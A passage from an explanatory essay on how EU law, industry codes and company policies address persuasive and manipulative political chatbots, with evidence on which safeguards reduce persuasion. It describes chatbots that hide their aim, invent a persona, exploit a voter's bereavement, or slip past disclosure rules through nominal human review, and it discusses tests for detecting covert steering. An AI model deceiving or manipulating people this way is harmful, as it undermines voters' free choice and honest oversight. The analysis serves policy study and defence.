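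Any campaign's chatbot meets the first condition. The second covers manipulative techniques as well as images flashed too briefly to notice. The Commission counts a technique as manipulative if it aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological vulnerabilities. The ban can cover a system that learned such techniques from its training data, or because they improved its scores, even if nobody intended the manipulation. It may also apply when people noticed the influence but could not resist it.

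Deception means presenting false or misleading information. The Commission is more lenient when a model states something false by accident, provided the developer has warned users, has built in safeguards, and does not intend the system for sensitive settings such as health or elections. A campaign whose chatbot invents an immigrant would therefore have little claim to this leniency.

The third condition requires the impairment to be substantial. The Commission includes forming opinions and beliefs, so a change in someone's political views could count. Authorities normally consider an average member of the group the system targets, but may look at particular people when the manipulation is personalised.

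Most political persuasion would not meet the fourth condition. The Commission mainly lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, and adds that wider harm to society may compound them. A voter who comes to support lower college fees for undocumented immigrants has suffered none of these, even if the chatbot lied about its purpose. Short-lived and reversible effects also count for less unless they occur often, and most of an AI's effect on opinion fades within months. But the number of people affected matters too, so a chatbot that deceived voters on a large scale might meet the condition.

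In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. The Commission considers this outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the ban doesn't cover a process harm unless a serious outcome harm is also likely. Miller and Rollnick, who deny that motivational interviewing is a way of tricking people, would presumably object to such a chatbot.

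Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but only when significant harm is likely. Loneliness does not qualify, because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a). A chatbot that asks a voter about his father because the campaign knows the father has just died would probably also fall outside Article 5(1)(b), but might fall under Article 5(1)(a).

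The Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason. A lawful persuader is open about the system's objectives, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it. The honest version of the conversation about the voter's father fits this description. A chatbot that conceals its aim doesn't, but the Act bans it only if it is likely to cause significant harm.

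Consumer law fills part of this gap. It does not require the harm to be significant, and the Commission notes that, according to the EU's Court of Justice, even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. A student lender that searched a thousand families for the most pitiable true story might therefore violate consumer law. The law would not cover a political campaign that did the same, because the campaign would not be selling anything.

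The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without weakening this ban. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, reports that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force and added two prohibited practices to the existing eight. The new bans have applied since 2 December (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). They cover AI systems that generate or alter certain material, such as sexually explicit images, and do not address persuasion (amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

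Nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will apply the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation. The European Commission's guidelines are non-binding, and each case needs its own assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that a year after the Act's prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any action under them.

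### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required companies to design chatbots so that people learn they are talking to an AI no later than their first exchange. In July, the European Commission (2026) approved the content of guidelines explaining this duty. By November, its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted.

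A campaign could not lawfully use a chatbot like "Nicole", the invented teacher, to talk with voters in the EU. Researchers could still run the experiment, because the Act exempts systems that exist only for scientific research.

The Commission says that a notice with only a vague reference to an "assistant" is not enough, so the text that offered Wisconsin voters a virtual assistant might fall short in the EU. One prominent notice usually suffices, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as those where people seek health advice, may be distressed or could become attached to the system. A chatbot for smokers would probably need reminders, and a canvassing chatbot that asks about the hardest time in a person's life might need them too.

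AI agents, which carry out tasks for someone, must also disclose whom they are acting for. If a canvassing chatbot counts as an agent, voters could learn more from this disclosure than from the AI notice, because people who know which campaign sent the chatbot can guess its purpose.

The disclosure duty has a gap that campaigns could use. If a person properly reviews a model's replies and sends them as the main correspondent, the voter need not be told that an AI wrote them. One volunteer could hold many conversations this way, as long as they properly reviewed the replies.

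The Commission also says that giving notice does not make a system lawful. A chatbot can tell people that it is an AI and still deceive them about other things.

### Duties on the companies that build the models

The EU has separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which includes a chapter on safety and security, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks under this chapter. One is harmful manipulation, and the others are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code had 29 signatories in February, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). The EU's AI Office has been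 able to enforce the underlying rules since August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It gives particular weight to multi-turn conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

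This description fits an AI canvasser with a hidden aim better than the ban does. A change in beliefs is enough to qualify, and a model could pose the risk while saying only true things. But the duty falls on the company that made the model, not the campaign that uses it. A developer could also judge the risk low because so few people agree to chat. In May 2025, Chen and colleagues similarly concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democratic societies, though they expected the risk to grow.

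Companies also set their own rules, which differ. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, leaving the subject to its usage policies and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the 2025 Model Spec, models were not to pursue an agenda of their own, and selective emphasis counted as one way of steering a user.

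Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. It treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Both documents come closer than the EU's ban to addressing the problem of a counsellor who follows up only on convenient remarks. But the company that wrote each document can change it, and instructions to a model don't guarantee its behaviour.

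### How much of the effect each safeguard removes

Several experiments compared conversations with and without something like a safeguard. Their topics, models and scales differ, so only large differences between their results are informative.

| Safeguard | Closest test | Reduction in the AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the persuader is an AI | Chen and colleagues, college fees | None detected |
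| Give the model no background on the person | Hackenburg and colleagues' eight instructions, UK policies | 0.43 of roughly 8 points (5%) |
| Say that the AI will try to change people's minds | Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | 1.8 of 10.9 points (17%, could be chance) |
| Warn that the AI is biased towards the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison, economic policy | 0.34 of 1.20 points (28%) |
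| Limit replies to human length and speed | Hackenburg and colleagues, UK policies | 4.2 of 13.9 points (30%) |
| Forbid evidence and reasoning | Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | 7.1 of 10.9 points (65%) |

In a July press release, the European Commission (2026) said that transparency would reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. Transparency does prevent deception about who is speaking, but it seems to do little against persuasion. Five weeks after the conversations, the difference between Nicole and the openly artificial Claude was only 0.018 points, give or take about 0.075. Chen and colleagues also cite three studies in which labels made little difference to how persuasive AI-written content was. The warning about political bias worked better, perhaps because it gave people a reason to distrust the source. If so, regulators might achieve more by requiring campaigns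 to disclose who is behind a chatbot than by requiring them to disclose that it is a chatbot.

Fact-checking would protect people from false claims, which they are bad at spotting themselves, but it would probably not make AI much less persuasive. In the contest with human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The total number of claims explained 89 percent of the differences in persuasion between groups of conversations, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. A model that replaced each false claim with a true one could be about as persuasive as before.

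A fact-checker has even less to check in a conversation built on listening. Hackenburg and colleagues' canvassing models persuaded people while making hardly any checkable claims. No filter would catch a true story, an open question, or a summary that leaves out a voter's objection that he paid his own fees.

Length limits remove more of the effect, but the restricted AI still moved opinion by almost 10 points. People also rated it as more human-like than the unrestricted version, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. A rule that made chatbots write like people could therefore work against a rule meant to remind users that they are talking to a machine. A length limit would also have had little effect on Chen and colleagues' canvassing prompt, because it already told Claude to keep each reply under 60 words.

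Restricting the use of personal data addresses a small effect, at least on average. A chatbot that asks good questions doesn't need a file on the voter, because the voter tells it what matters to him. Data rules are more useful against the worst case, in which the campaign already knows that the voter's father has died and has the chatbot ask about him.

### Finding a hidden aim

A rule against hidden aims would address listening more directly, since the harm in a fake history project lies in what the chatbot conceals. But a hidden aim is hard to prove, because a historian and a campaign could both ask, "What did your father do?" In Argyle and colleagues' interviews about politics, GPT-4's messages looked almost the same whether it was promoting a liberal position or a conservative one.

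Regulators would therefore need the operator's instructions to the model, or a way to test the chatbot themselves. Suppose a chatbot claims to help voters think through a ballot question neutrally. A tester could play a voter who gives one reason for each side in the same message, in random order, and record which reason the chatbot asks about. A neutral chatbot should pick each side about half the time. If it favours one side 60 percent of the time, about 200 conversations would give the tester an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias.

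This test would not catch every kind of steering. A chatbot could ask about both reasons equally and still include only one in its summary, so testers would have to score summaries too. The test would also be irrelevant to a campaign that openly argues for one side.

### How developers measure the risk

Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's early approach to measuring persuasion. OpenAI rated its 2024 model o1 a medium risk for political persuasion, based mainly on how persuasive people judged its messages to be. Research on political messages has found that perceived persuasiveness rarely correlates with actual attitude change, so the rating could have been too high or too low.

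An early Anthropic evaluation avoided this mistake by asking people for their opinion before and after they read an argument. Chen and colleagues still have doubts about it because Anthropic compared AI and human arguments across different claims rather than within each claim, so easier claims could make one side look more persuasive. Repeat participants were also much more common among those who read human arguments.

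Both companies tested single messages. More recent evaluations use conversations and measure what people think afterwards. In Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative cues in the model's replies. More cues did not lead to significantly more changes of mind. A developer has to measure manipulative methods and persuasive power separately, because a low score on one does not imply a low score on the other.

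Hackenburg and colleagues, working partly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recently compared the persuasive power of AI and human experts in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first two experiments, they estimated each human persuader's effect, counting coached debaters once before and once after coaching. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI's average. The AI's lead was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

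This design compares AI with strong human competitors, which Chen and colleagues had found missing from many earlier studies. However, it measures persuasion, not manipulation. The models were told to provide information, so the result provides little evidence about what a model could do if it lied about its aim or invented a life story.

The measured effect also depends on when researchers measure it. The AI's effect was nearly seven times as large immediately after the conversation as months later. The later figure is the better guide to lasting changes in prejudice, but the immediate figure is more relevant for a chatbot that talks to voters the night before an election, even if the effect would disappear by the following month.

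Measuring opinions instead of actions can change which model looks most dangerous. Models that led with information were good at changing opinions about petitions but produced the fewest signatures. A developer that tested only for changes in opinion might restrict fact-heavy conversations and overlook a model that is good at helping people plan when and how to act.

These tests also measure the effect of one conversation at a time, although many people talk to the same assistant every week. Hackenburg and colleagues write that the consequences of AI's advantage may depend on how often people converse with it. The EU's code asks developers to show that their tests are a reasonable guide to how a model behaves outside them, and to document any differences. One conversation with a paid participant is very different from months of unpaid use, so a developer relying on such a test would have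 a lot to justify and document.

### What stricter rules would block

If lawmakers dropped the condition of significant harm from the EU's ban, campaigns could no longer use chatbots that lie about their purpose, but the ban might also deter honest counselling. A counselling chatbot that asks a smoker more about his daughter than about the quiet ten minutes he gets from a cigarette is trying to influence him through something he cares about. A cautious company might decide that this is too close to exploiting a vulnerability and make its chatbot recite health statistics instead.

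Recital 29 of the Act offers some protection by stating that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, including psychological treatment, or ordinary advertising that complies with the law. But a charity's chatbot for smokers may not count as medical treatment, and the recital has no exception for conversations meant to reduce prejudice. These conversations hardly need an exception at present, because they are unlikely to cause significant harm.

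Forbidding evidence and reasoning reduced persuasion more than any other safeguard in the table, but it also had the clearest drawback, because evidence was what corrected the false beliefs. The warning about political bias had a similar drawback. The chatbot was arguing for views that most academic economists accept, so by reducing persuasion, the warning also made people more likely to keep mistaken beliefs.

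Length limits might reduce the model's effectiveness less, since halving its words did not make it worse at weakening belief in conspiracy theories. But a limit of 50 words per reply would be much stricter than that.

A company could instead have its models refuse to persuade anyone about politics. That would stop campaigns that use AI to reduce prejudice as well as those that use it to spread prejudice. Models can use the same method for either purpose, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. But refusal could also favor richer groups. They point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with rivals who can more easily pay for advertisements and professional canvassers.

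Refusing only some requests creates a different problem. If the most persuasive model available produces arguments for only one side of an issue, whoever chooses that side has considerable influence over the debate. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could move from the users of persuasive AI to its suppliers, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

Requiring chatbots to state their purpose at the start would interfere less with the useful conversations. Someone who contacts a stop-smoking service already knows its purpose, and a warning made no clear difference to believers in conspiracy theories. It is less clear how much the requirement would interfere with deep canvassing. People in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's surveys reacted worse to a campaign trying to persuade them than to one trying to inform them. No one seems to have tested an AI canvasser that begins by telling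 people it is meant to change their minds.
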